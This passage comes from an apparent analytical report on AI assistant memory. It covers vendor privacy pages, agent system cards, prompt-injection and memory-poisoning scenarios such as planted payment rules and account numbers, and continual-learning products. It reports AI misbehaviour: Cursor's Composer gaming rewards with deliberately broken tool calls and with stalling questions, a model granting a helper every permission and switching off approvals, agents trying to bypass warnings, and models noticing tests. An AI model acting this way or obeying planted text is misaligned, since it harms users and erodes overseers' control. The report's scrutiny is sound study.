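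Users can read their own chats, but the chats don't show what the system concluded from them. Users can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers, but OpenAI doesn't promise that the answer will be complete. OpenAI could argue that a complete record would be too long to read.

In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, a user named Deltarune complained that the summary reused outdated information and gave users less control over individual items. Another user had relied on saved memories to control ChatGPT's tone, and after the change found it more "affirmation-heavy" and "overly agreeable". These are only a few complaints, and nobody checked whether the summary caused the change in tone. Previously, though, a user could have tried to fix this kind of problem by editing an item in a list. A staff member replied that the summary was not meant to replace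 saved memories and passed the complaints on. According to the October help page, users can switch back to saved memories where the option is available, though OpenAI labels them "legacy".

### The sentence about health details

A December 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* included a firmer version of the promise from the 2024 launch. OpenAI wrote that it had trained ChatGPT "not to proactively remember sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user asked it to. By October 2026, OpenAI had removed that sentence and instead wrote that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. It also advised users to review their settings and sources.

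The promise that ChatGPT holds back sensitive details by itself was still in a July 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, a help page for an end-of-year recap of 2025. It was still there in September, but the October memory page doesn't include it. Both pages say that OpenAI may use chats and memories to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on, that it doesn't train on business accounts by default, and that users can review and delete what ChatGPT remembers.

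Both pages could be accurate, since a model trained not to save health details may still save them by mistake or when asked. The recap page also describes the older system, in which ChatGPT notifies the user each time it saves something, so the promise may never have covered background synthesis. Or OpenAI may have dropped the promise and forgotten to update the recap page. In each case, someone who read only the October page would conclude that they were responsible for keeping a diagnosis out of memory.

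OpenAI gives hospitals more protection than individual users. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, it leaves improved memory off by default. It warns that its agreement with the customer on handling patient data does not cover the feature, and that staff should not enter patient data when using it. For people who type a diagnosis into a personal account, OpenAI offers only the advice to check their settings or use a temporary chat.

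OpenAI also changed its advice about temporary chats. In December 2025, it promised that these chats would not use existing memories. By October 2026 they could, unless the user chose "Unpersonalized" before the first message, so a user who followed the old advice might unexpectedly get an answer influenced by memory.

Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* quotes a June 2026 FAQ in which OpenAI explained that saved memories went stale and could contradict each other, for example "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". This explanation was also gone from the page by October.

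### Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI

Anthropic tells users in *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* (copy from late November 2026) that everything Claude remembers is in a list of topics they can read, edit and delete. Claude can also search old chats, and those searches appear in the conversation with links to the chats it used. Anthropic says it applies safeguards and runs evaluations on memory "to help keep users safe", but it doesn't describe either.

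The page also has Anthropic's list of things Claude never stores, which includes financial account numbers. The August launch post did not mention them. If the rule works, it would block a false bank account number planted in a document, but not a planted note saying that a certain supplier's invoices need no second check.

In the previous version of Claude's memory, deleting a conversation also removed it from Claude's summary, normally within 24 hours. In the new version, memory entries from a deleted conversation stay until the user deletes them separately or, in some organisations, a retention period runs out. Anthropic did not mention this change in its launch post.

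Anthropic later also reversed its rule on what happens when an organisation's owner turns memory off. According to an August 2026 copy of the same help page, doing so immediately and permanently deleted every member's entries. By late November, the entries stayed in place, and Claude could use them again if the owner turned memory back on. This protects against losing everyone's entries with one click, but members can't view or delete their entries in settings while memory is off. On Enterprise plans, Anthropic logs when an owner switches memory on or off but doesn't log members' edits, so an investigator couldn't use that log to find out who had changed a particular entry.

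Google is more direct about sensitive data. On 26 October 2026, its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and accompanying answers told users that with memory on, Gemini "may use sensitive info" from their chats to personalise its responses. Google told users to delete a past chat if they wanted Gemini to stop using something in it. The same step may fail in ChatGPT and is not enough in Claude. Deletion also doesn't remove chats that human reviewers have already seen, which Google disconnects from the user's account and keeps for up to three years. If a user deletes an email that Gemini has drawn on, its responses may take days to reflect the change. Google also says that its label showing that a response used saved information can be wrong.

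Microsoft stated in August 2026 that consumer Copilot "does not remember demographic or other sensitive data", repeating a sentence it had used in December 2025. Further down the August page, Microsoft is more cautious. It says that it has designed Copilot not to personalise answers using certain sensitive topics and that it filters past conversations for them, but that users should still take care. Copilot Health, an optional feature that uses health information with the user's permission, is an exception. According to separate documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's workplace assistant, Microsoft keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, even if the chat they came from is gone.

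On the consumer page, Microsoft also reminds users that Copilot is a tool, not a person, with no opinions or emotions of its own, and suggests that anyone who finds a conversation "confusing or emotionally heavy" take a break or talk to someone they trust. Microsoft left this out when it promoted Copilot as a companion that helps people feel understood. Here it identifies a harm to the user but doesn't connect it with memory.

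Meta's help pages are the vaguest. In a March 2026 copy of one page, Meta says that Meta AI saves relevant details automatically but that "certain topics", which it doesn't list, may require an explicit request. Meta told users in its launch post that they could delete memories at any time, but it adds on a second help page that the assistant may still refer to a deleted detail if the user has discussed it recently.

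| Assistant and date of page | Sensitive data | Retention | Use in training | Hostile content in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, October 2026 | Can appear if the user shares it | Saved memories until deleted, then logs for up to 30 days | Chats and memories, if the setting is on | Silent |
| Claude, November 2026 | Off by default, and some kinds never saved | Until deleted, or until an organisation's limit | Not covered | Silent |
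| Gemini, October 2026 | Memory may use it | Chats for 18 months by default, reviewed chats for up to three years | Chats, if the activity setting is on | Warns about web tasks and outside apps, but not memory |
| Copilot, August 2026 | Not remembered, except in Copilot Health | Conversations for 18 months by default | Conversations, unless the user opts out | Silent |
| Meta AI, March 2026 | Some topics only on request | No period given | Interactions with the assistant | Silent |

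All five companies answer questions about data on their help pages, but none discusses persona drift or horizon-extending incentives there. They tell users whether their chats may go into training, but not what the training rewards. Some of the data they describe would be useful to a developer that wanted to reward return visits. Google keeps information about how often a person uses Gemini until that person deletes their Google account. Microsoft trains its models partly on how people interact with advertisements and, if a user's settings allow it, uses their Copilot conversations to personalise advertisements. Meta may do the same with conversations in some regions, whereas Google says it doesn't currently use Gemini chats for advertising. None of this shows that any company rewards return visits, but the companies don't say on these pages whether usage figures help them decide which version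 to release, which is the kind of outer loop that Krueger and colleagues tested.

### Advice to programmers

Programmers who build their own agents need different advice, because they run the memory themselves. With Anthropic's memory tool, Claude never touches the storage directly. It sends a request, such as "create this file with this text", and the programmer's application decides whether to carry it out. That gives the programmer a place to check every note before it is stored. In its September 2026 documentation, Anthropic recommends four safeguards at that point:

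- *Sensitive data.* Claude "usually refuses" to write it down. For stronger guarantees, the programmer should add a check that strips it out before the application saves the file.
- *Size.* The application should cap how large a file can grow, and perhaps how much of it Claude can read at once.
- *Expiry.* The programmer should periodically delete files that nobody has opened for a long time.
- *Location.* The application should reject any request for a file outside the memory directory. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one level", so a request for `/memories/../passwords.txt` starts in the right directory and ends outside it. The application has to work out where the path really leads before it acts.

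Most of this advice had already appeared by November 2025, when the tool was in beta. Anthropic told programmers then that they "may want to" validate more strictly for sensitive information. By September 2026, it told them to do so if they wanted stronger guarantees, and it had added a sentence making the safeguards the programmer's responsibility. The older version explained more directly that malicious input could use paths to reach other files.

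Neither version has advice about hostile text inside a memory file. Suppose an agent that handles invoices reads a supplier's document with a hidden instruction and saves the note "Invoices from this supplier don't need approval". The note contains no personal data, takes up one line and sits in the right directory, so it passes three of the four checks. The fourth, expiry of unused files, probably won't catch it either, because Claude looks through its memory directory before each task and would keep opening a note that seems relevant to invoices. Anthropic also suggests telling Claude to write down only information relevant to a given topic, but that wouldn't exclude the false note, which is relevant to the agent's work.

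Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (June 2026) addresses this gap. It warns that untrusted content can influence memory indirectly, and recommends storing something only when it reflects what the user legitimately wants and has a clear record of where it came from. It also recommends that ordinary software, rather than instructions to the model, control who can read which memories, because a model can be persuaded to ignore an instruction. This security reasoning applies directly to the invoice agent. Anthropic's command for creating a memory file has fields for the file's location and text, but none for its origin. A programmer who followed Microsoft's advice would have to add that record, and could then make the application refuse any payment rule that came from a supplier's document.

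## System cards for agents and models

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and read connected accounts such as Google Drive. OpenAI launched it without ChatGPT's memory, which already drew on all of a user's past chats and would have made the agent more useful. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company wrote that it would disable memory at launch to reduce the risk of prompt injections "attempting to exfiltrate data from memory", which means sending the data to someone who shouldn't have it. It added that it might revisit the decision.

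This is the clearest case of a safety argument about memory changing a product. OpenAI identified the attack in the system card and removed the information an attacker would seek, which addressed both security and privacy.

### Why OpenAI switched memory off

OpenAI tested the agent by putting hostile instructions where it would come across them while browsing and counting how often it resisted them. The table compares the agent with versions of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, that ran on the models 4o and o3.

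| Attempts resisted in the visual browser | Operator 4o | Operator o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Extracting data already in the agent's context | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Extracting data that the agent must first take steps to fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent was better than both versions of Operator at ignoring stray instructions, but worse than Operator o3 at protecting data. More than a fifth of attempts to extract data from its context succeeded, as did a third of those that needed active steps. OpenAI tested the model without the monitors and filters used in the product, so the product was safer than these figures suggest. OpenAI didn't say how many cases it tried, so the two-point gap in the middle row may be due to chance.

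OpenAI doesn't connect these scores with its decision about memory, but they make the decision easy to understand. A saved memory would be in the agent's context from the start, like the data in the middle row, while old chats that the agent could search would be like the data in the bottom row. Suppose a user who once told ChatGPT about a miscarriage asks the agent to compare prices for garden furniture. With memory on, an attacker could use a page about garden chairs to try to extract that information. Without memory, the attacker could get it only if the user had connected an account that mentions it.

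Many users would connect a mailbox, which usually reveals more than a list of saved memories. OpenAI left such connections available and, on its help page *ChatGPT agent*, told users to enable only the apps they needed for the task. One could defend treating connections differently from memory because users choose to connect a mailbox, whereas memory carries into every task, but OpenAI didn't make that argument. According to the same page, the agent also kept cookies across sessions, so a user who logged in to a shop one week could still be logged in the next.

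OpenAI's stated reason for switching memory off is that data could leak from it. Switching it off also keeps hostile content out of memory, but OpenAI didn't mention this risk, known as memory poisoning. The two risks need different remedies. Blocking an agent from writing to memory doesn't stop it from leaking a diagnosis already stored there, and an agent that can't read memory can still save a false account number that affects a later chat.

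### Watch mode and confirmations

With memory off, most of the remaining safeguards worked within a single task. One was watch mode, which paused the agent if the user became inactive or moved away from the conversation. OpenAI turned it on when the agent used its visual browser somewhere sensitive, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and kept it on for the rest of the task.

OpenAI also trained the agent to ask before doing anything that affects the outside world, such as buying something or sending an email. In tests, it asked in 91 per cent of the cases where it should have, though OpenAI thinks the true rate is higher because the test had flaws. Among critical actions, it asked before 100 per cent of financial transactions and changes to who can open a document, and before 99.9 per cent of high-stakes messages. OpenAI also tested the agent by hand on eight tasks where it could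 easily have shared sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight.

Confirmations work better against some harms than others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later experiment in which the company put its models into simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, first without a written policy on when to ask the user and then with one. The table gives the share of relevant tests in which each harm occurred.

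| Harm | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | With policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut unauthorised transactions by four fifths in the older model but made no real difference to leaks of private data in the newer one. A likely explanation is that a model has an obvious point to stop and ask before making a purchase, but it can include private data in a message the user requested.

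A confirmation also shows the user what the agent is about to do, but not necessarily why. If someone planted a false account number in the agent's memory three weeks ago, a request to pay the rent into that account looks normal. Watch mode wouldn't help either, because the user would see a payment that looks correct. Catching the mistake requires a record of where the number came from, which is a form of cross-session oversight.

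OpenAI's Compliance API, which gives administrators at business customers access to logs, included conversations with ChatGPT agent but not the agent's individual actions, such as what it did on its virtual computer. An investigator could read what an employee had asked for but would have to infer from the conversation what the agent did.

### How memory came back

OpenAI seems never to have restored memory to ChatGPT agent. The release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025), have only two entries, for the launch and for the extension to Enterprise and Edu plans that August. OpenAI has since withdrawn the product, and memory returned in the agents that followed it.

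In October 2025, OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, which it has since discontinued. Willison's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) described its optional "browser memories", which let ChatGPT remember details of the pages a user had visited. According to the passage Willison quoted, these memories improve chat answers and suggestions, but the passage doesn't specify whether the browser's agent mode could use them. Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained an AI attacker to look for weaknesses, and in one demonstration an agent asked to write an out-of-office reply instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. The company used such failures to retrain the agent. The post advised users to stay logged out where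 possible, check confirmation requests carefully and give narrow instructions, but it didn't discuss memory.

By April 2026, agents for business customers had memory. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* listed it among the things an agent could use, along with files, code and tools. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI subscribers get new ‘workspace agents’ to automate complex tasks across teams* (2026) dates the launch to 22 April, nine months after ChatGPT agent, and reports that OpenAI designed these agents as "persistent assistants". OpenAI wrote that built-in safeguards help agents follow their instructions when they encounter misleading content. Administrators could see every agent's configuration, updates and runs, and could suspend an agent.

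Memory returned for individual users on 9 July 2026 with ChatGPT Work, which replaced ChatGPT agent. The launch post, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), describes approvals, scheduled tasks and an automatic reviewer that checks important actions before they happen, but it doesn't mention memory. The post also announces that the Compliance API covers the agent's actions, which fills the gap in the older logs.

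The details come from an outsider's account, *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026). Shlok explored the product for several days, partly by questioning the agent, and concluded that ChatGPT gives the agent a synthesised profile of the user at the start of each task. The agent can use this profile but can't change it. It can also call a tool that searches the user's earlier chats and tasks and returns relevant excerpts. Shlok suspects that OpenAI keeps memory outside the agent's own computer partly as a guardrail, and partly because rebuilding ChatGPT's existing systems would be a lot of work.

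If Shlok is right, a deceived agent can't write a false note for later sessions. Hostile text might still get into the profile indirectly, if the process that writes the profile also reads the agent's tasks. But the design again puts the profile in the context of an agent that reads untrusted pages, which OpenAI prevented in 2025, and the search tool lets the agent fetch more.

OpenAI may have decided that its models had become resistant enough to prompt injection. In OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, which belongs to the family that powered ChatGPT Work at launch, resisted 96.23 per cent of indirect prompt injections, and GPT-6 Astra later resisted 99.79 per cent. A harder benchmark from the security company Gray Swan gives the attacker up to fifteen attempts at each scenario. At least one attempt worked in an estimated 27 per cent of scenarios against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 per cent against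 Astra. These figures are not directly comparable with the 78 and 67 per cent of 2025, because the attacks are different. They could reasonably have supported an argument that memory was now safe enough to restore. OpenAI did not make that argument in its launch post for ChatGPT Work, although it had told users in 2025 why it was removing memory.

OpenAI was more cautious with Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Memories* page for programmers, Codex's memories are off by default and weren't available at launch in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. OpenAI also tells programmers to keep rules that must always apply in a separate file instead of relying on memory.

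### From one response to a long conversation

ChatGPT agent's system card covered a product without memory. OpenAI's 2026 cards accompanied models that people use with memory, so it matters how long a period of behaviour their tests cover. A test can cover a single response, a whole conversation, a long task or several linked sessions, but an hour-long test will miss a fault that takes three weeks to develop.

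In many of OpenAI's standard safety tests, the model writes one message to continue a difficult conversation, and the tester checks whether that message breaks a policy. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI also did this with a broad sample of recent conversations. It removed names and other identifying details, cut the previous model's last answer and had GPT-5.5 write a new one. This let it estimate how often the new model would misbehave in ordinary use. It expected about 0.056 per cent of responses to be possible harassment violations. OpenAI cautioned that such estimates "reflect a particular point in time", because users' requests and the company's methods change.

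This method tests a new model on real conversations, some of them long, but the old model wrote the earlier answers in each one. If the old model had talked the man with the café out of his worst ideas, a new model that flatters more would join only at the final message, when the plan is already sensible and a little praise does no harm. Finding out what kind of plan he would have had after a month with the new model would require running the whole month with it.

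OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a test in which another AI system plays a user who is in distress or becoming emotionally dependent. The simulated user responds to whatever the model says, so an unwise early answer can make the rest of the conversation worse. OpenAI grades every assistant message in this test, but only the last one in its standard tests. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the failure rates are higher than in ordinary use.

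OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, gives results for several generations as the share of assistant messages that complied with OpenAI's policies.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant at launch | 99.6% | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant after its June update | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
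| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

The June update greatly improved results on self-harm, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost about half of that gain. OpenAI acknowledged that the decline was statistically significant. It released the model anyway, saying it had seen no increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users, and promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

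Because these are rates per message, they can make a long conversation look safer than it is. At 96.1 per cent, about one message in 26 breaks the policy on emotional reliance. If failures were independent, the chance that a conversation with 20 assistant messages had none would be 0.961 to the power of 20, or about 45 per cent. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, so the true share of conversations without a failure, which OpenAI doesn't report, may be a good deal higher.

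These tests improve on grading single responses, and they qualify both cards as "tested" on harm to the user. But each test covers only one conversation, so it can capture a user repeatedly asking for reassurance but not one who gradually stops phoning a sister. Adding memory to the simulation would take little extra work. OpenAI could run each conversation twice, once with an empty memory and once with a stored profile in which the user "finds ChatGPT easier to talk to than people", and compare the scores. Neither card reports such a comparison in its account of the simulated conversations.

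The trial with real users may be the closest OpenAI came to testing with memory, since many of them presumably had memory switched on. That would be a good reason to give the trial some weight, even though it contradicted the laboratory result. But OpenAI summarised the trial in one sentence, without saying how many people took part or for how long, so an outsider can't judge whether it would have caught a problem that grows slowly.

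### Long tasks and linked tasks

Agents need different tests because they can do damage without writing anything objectionable. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on long coding tasks in which it had to undo its own changes to a set of files while leaving the user's alone. It did this much better than its predecessor. But in a separate test on OpenAI's internal coding work, it sometimes acted as though existing work was its own. This kind of confusion is more likely to matter when an agent returns to the same files week after week.

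OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to Codex. It kept the earlier part of each task unchanged and had Astra take the last turn, with a simulator in place of the outside tools. Astra took seriously unwanted actions in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 34, the user had asked for a helper that would run every hour, fix failing tests and merge code. Astra gave the helper every available permission and switched off the requirement to approve each action. Astra made this mistake in a single turn, but the helper would have kept those permissions each time it ran.

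The same card includes a test of "safety context", an OpenAI safeguard that combines warning signs from several of a user's conversations. This appears to be the limited safety use of earlier chats that OpenAI describes on its help pages. OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intention, and Astra did better than its predecessor on every set. This puts OpenAI at "tested" on cross-session oversight, at least for users who may be in danger or may endanger others. Because the safeguard is designed to detect warning signs about the user, the test doesn't show whether OpenAI would notice changes in an assistant's own behaviour.

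On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card for a new product called dots. A dot is an always-on agent with its own computer and browser in the cloud. It does recurring work and contacts its user through ChatGPT, text messages, email and Slack. OpenAI had already published tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model dots run on, but it designed several more to find out whether persistence changes how the model behaves.

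In one experiment, OpenAI gave Astra a "time budget" of four minutes, thirty minutes, four hours or a year, with a clock it could consult and a way to wait. OpenAI then repeated tests of whether the model respects warnings and barriers. Astra tried to get round warnings in 17.2 per cent of runs with the four-minute budget, 15.4 per cent with thirty minutes or four hours, and 15.0 per cent with a year, so a longer deadline didn't make it more inclined to push past restrictions. OpenAI pointed out that the one-year setting was unlike anything in the model's training and that the model spent less simulated time on its tasks there, so the small improvement may only mean that it did less.

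A simulated year of this kind is only a date on a clock. The model doesn't handle twelve months of emails, corrections and staff changes, or build up a year of notes. The test also provides little evidence about horizon-extending incentives, because it varies how long the model may work but not what training rewards. OpenAI doesn't discuss those rewards in the appendix.

In another test, a dot received 500 simulated emails in each of 100 runs, including 166 attacks written by an AI system that had access to the dot's rules. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. By a common statistical rule of thumb, no failures in 100 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent per run. In a second version, the attacker repeatedly revised a single email and failed in all 2,638 attempts. The dot started with a fresh context each time, so this version can't show whether a series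 of innocent-looking messages could gradually win a dot's trust. Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures. OpenAI changed its confirmation policy in response and judged the remaining problems acceptable because they were hard to exploit.

The most informative test for persistence gave the dot a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a last task, all in one lasting environment. What the dot was allowed to do often changed between tasks without notice, so it had to work out the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI found no severe violations, but dots committed moderate ones, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6 per cent of runs with seven tasks and 19.7 per cent of runs with twelve.

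Some increase is inevitable, because a longer run has more opportunities for a mistake. If every task carried the same independent risk p, the chance of at least one violation in n tasks would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A violation rate of 8.6 per cent over seven tasks implies a risk of about 1.3 per cent per task. At that risk, about 14 per cent of runs with twelve tasks would include a violation. OpenAI observed 19.7 per cent, or about 1.8 per cent per task. The risk may therefore have grown with the dot's history, which would be a concern for an agent that runs for months. This calculation assumes that OpenAI counted violations at any point in a run, and if there were few runs, the difference could be due to chance. Results for twelve tasks improved when OpenAI also gave the model an explicit budget for reasoning, so the problem may be partly fixable.

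This test covers several linked sessions, where a session is defined as one agent task. OpenAI describes the environment as persistent but doesn't say whether dots had ChatGPT's memory in the test. If they did, the test measured how well they keep old information out of new work, but otherwise dots with memory would have more old information to misuse in real use than they had in the test.

| OpenAI card | Span tested | What the test covers |
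|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | One task | Resisting data extraction and asking for confirmation, in a product with memory off |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | One response, one conversation and one long task | Replayed chats, simulated users and changes to code |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | One response and one conversation | Simulated users in distress |
| GPT-5.6, August 2026 | One response and one conversation | The same simulations, with scores over several generations |
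| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | One response, one conversation and one long task, plus warning signs from several conversations | Replayed coding work, simulated workplaces and safety context |
| Dots appendix, September 2026 | Up to twelve linked tasks | Keeping to changing limits in one lasting environment |

The OpenAI tests in the dots appendix covered longer spans than those in any earlier entry. When OpenAI describes the 2026 tests in the table, it never says whether ChatGPT's memory was on. It ran many of them on the model without the systems that surround it in the product, so memory was probably off in those.

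### A snapshot of a system that keeps changing

When assistants had no memory, two people who opened a new conversation with the same question were using nearly the same system, so a developer could test it once and learn something about everyone's first message. With memory, the two people's contexts differ before either types anything, and they continue to diverge without a new release.

A system card can still show that a model with specific weights, tested on a specific date, resists a certain share of attacks or handles a certain kind of conversation better than its predecessor. Those results also apply when users have memory turned on, as long as memory doesn't change the behaviour being tested. That is plausible for some behaviours, such as refusing when a stranger asks outright for help making a weapon. It is much less plausible for sycophancy or emotional dependence, because what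 the assistant has stored about a person affects how it treats them.

Persona drift is even harder to test for, because a tester has to measure the same assistant at least twice, before and after a long period of use. In the dots appendix, OpenAI compared dots with the same model in Codex, and short time budgets with long ones, but it didn't compare a new dot with one that had worked for the same person for several months.

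One difficulty with simulating those months is that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Astra's written reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6 per cent of cases in the replayed coding tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original work, which several models had done. Astra still had fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI excluded cases where either model seemed aware of being tested. But a simulated year has to be consistent across thousands of invented messages, which gives a model many more chances to notice signs of a test.

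OpenAI also couldn't have tested a customer's dot after six months, because no customer had one before launch. Its employees had been using dots, and it tested the automatic reviewer on edited records of their work, so it had at least some evidence from real use, but it doesn't say how long those dots had been running. OpenAI updated the Astra card on three dates in its first month, for corrections, new models and a new product. It could update the card again with results from dots that have been running since September.

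## Announcements of continual learning

A dot's history keeps growing, but OpenAI changes the underlying model's weights only with a new release. Some companies now sell models whose weights change while customers use them, in one case as often as every five hours. The term "continual learning" is also applied to research prototypes that alter themselves as they read and to products that only store notes. Judging the safety of any of these systems requires knowing what changes and which signal drives the change.

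### Models that learn as they read

In November 2025, two Google researchers proposed a middle ground between a context that changes with every word and weights that stay frozen. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a model as a set of nested learning problems, each updating its own weights at its own rate. Their prototype, Hope, can also modify how it updates its own memory.

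Hope builds on an earlier Google design called Titans. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) presents Titans as a way to handle very long texts by updating a model's core memory while it runs. According to The Decoder's *Google outlines MIRAS and Titans, a possible path toward continuously learning AI*, Titans combines precise attention to recent text with a separate long-term memory that stores surprising information. In a hundred pages of standard contract terms, for example, it might store the one clause with an odd penalty. This kind of learning doesn't reward a model for pleasing its user, because it depends on surprise rather than approval. But it may help attackers, since an instruction hidden among hotel reviews is probably the most surprising sentence on the page and so may be stored.

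The one danger Behrouz and Mirrokni discuss is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones. They explain how it arises, so the post rates as "reasoned", but they treat it only as a loss of skill. A model can also forget its safety training, so the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay suggests separating "stable" components, which hold safety behaviours, from "plastic" ones that learn during use. Hope's slowest-changing weights might serve as the stable components, though Behrouz and Mirrokni don't propose this.

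Hope seems to have remained a research project. An independent reproduction, *HOPE*, has only 30.6 million weights, and its documentation lists no official code or weights from Google. A year after Google's post, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) drew attention to a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a language model adjusts its own weights. Fan's team gave the model a damaged version of itself to repair, and larger models did this better. A developer might use such a method to restore refusals that a model had gradually lost. But the model needs some standard for what counts as damage, and with the wrong one it could remove a restriction that its developer added on purpose.

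### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, already trains its models on data from live use. It began with Tab, a model that suggests edits as a programmer types. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect data for the next round of training. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

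Cursor described a similar process for its coding agent, Composer, in March 2026 (the date is from Daily Dose of Data Science). It uses reinforcement learning, training that strengthens rewarded behaviour. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor's software records how programmers respond to Composer's work, such as whether they keep an edit or send a dissatisfied reply. Cursor turns billions of words' worth of these interactions into rewards and uses them to adjust all of the model's weights. It then tests the new version, mainly to check that it hasn't become worse, and releases it to users, whose reactions feed the next round. The cycle takes about five hours.

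Cursor trains on real users because it finds programmers much harder to simulate than their computers. In a trial with Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13 per cent.

Jackson and colleagues also disclosed two cases of reward gaming, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developer wanted. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. As a hypothetical example, suppose that success adds 1 point, failure subtracts 1 point and Composer has a 20 per cent chance of success. An attempt with working calls is then worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, while a discarded example is worth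 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it was not penalised for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask some of these questions, but the reward never began to favour editing again, and the rate of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not intervened. Cursor noticed the trend by monitoring many sessions together and changed the reward. A programmer would have had trouble recognising the problem, because a single unnecessary question looks like caution.

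The post is "decisive" on reward gaming because Cursor changed its training in response. However, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) warns that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Its alternative is to confine what a model learns from detected cheating to a set of weights and remove them after training, which worked in small models with simple monitors. Cursor's penalty for broken tool calls is less likely to have this effect, because software can reliably check whether a call is valid.

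Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users want the work done, so each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report". While training the later Composer 2.5, Cursor used simulated exercises in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature and earned reward by passing tests. Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* reported that the model gamed one of these exercises by reverse engineering.

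The argument is convincing for faults that users dislike and notice quickly. But Cursor found the excessive questions through its own monitoring, and it doesn't report that users complained. Composer also usually gets its feedback within an hour, so discovering a security hole a month later would be too late to affect the reward. Users may also reward a fault they enjoy, such as flattery. The man with the café would keep the flattering paragraphs of his business plan, and OpenAI had already withdrawn a GPT-4o update for sycophancy in 2025.

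Composer can also affect the people who score it. If several good versions lead programmers to check its edits less carefully, more edits will stay in the code even if their quality doesn't improve. Krueger and colleagues studied this kind of effect, in which a system changes its own future inputs. Jackson and colleagues don't discuss this effect, privacy, or drift in values in their post.

### A model for each customer

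Composer is one model for many users, though Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations. Engram, a start-up, trains separate models for teams. Venture Capital Access Online's *Engram Launches with $98M to Build AI That Actually Knows Your Organization* (2026) reports that the company launched commercially on 23 June and that Microsoft, Notion and the legal AI company Harvey were early partners. Microsoft and Notion were still testing its models.

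Engram's founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, explained in Sequoia Capital's interview *Memory and Continual Learning* how the company turns a team's documents, conversations and feedback into training material. Engram often uses this material to train an adapter, a comparatively small set of weights added to an existing model. The model can then answer from what it has learned about the team instead of rereading the same files. Biderman said this can cut the amount of text the model processes a hundredfold.

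On safety, Lin wanted to keep work and personal memory separate. Biderman said that training must avoid "destroying the model" and that models should change "in a way that's not harmful", but didn't specify the harm. Biderman also said that Engram tries to filter its training data as little as possible, because people see a lot of rubbish on TikTok and still don't "go off the rails". This is a weak analogy for a workplace, where someone may plant false information. If Engram trained a model on a document in which a supplier claimed that invoices need no approval, deleting the document wouldn't remove that rule from the model.

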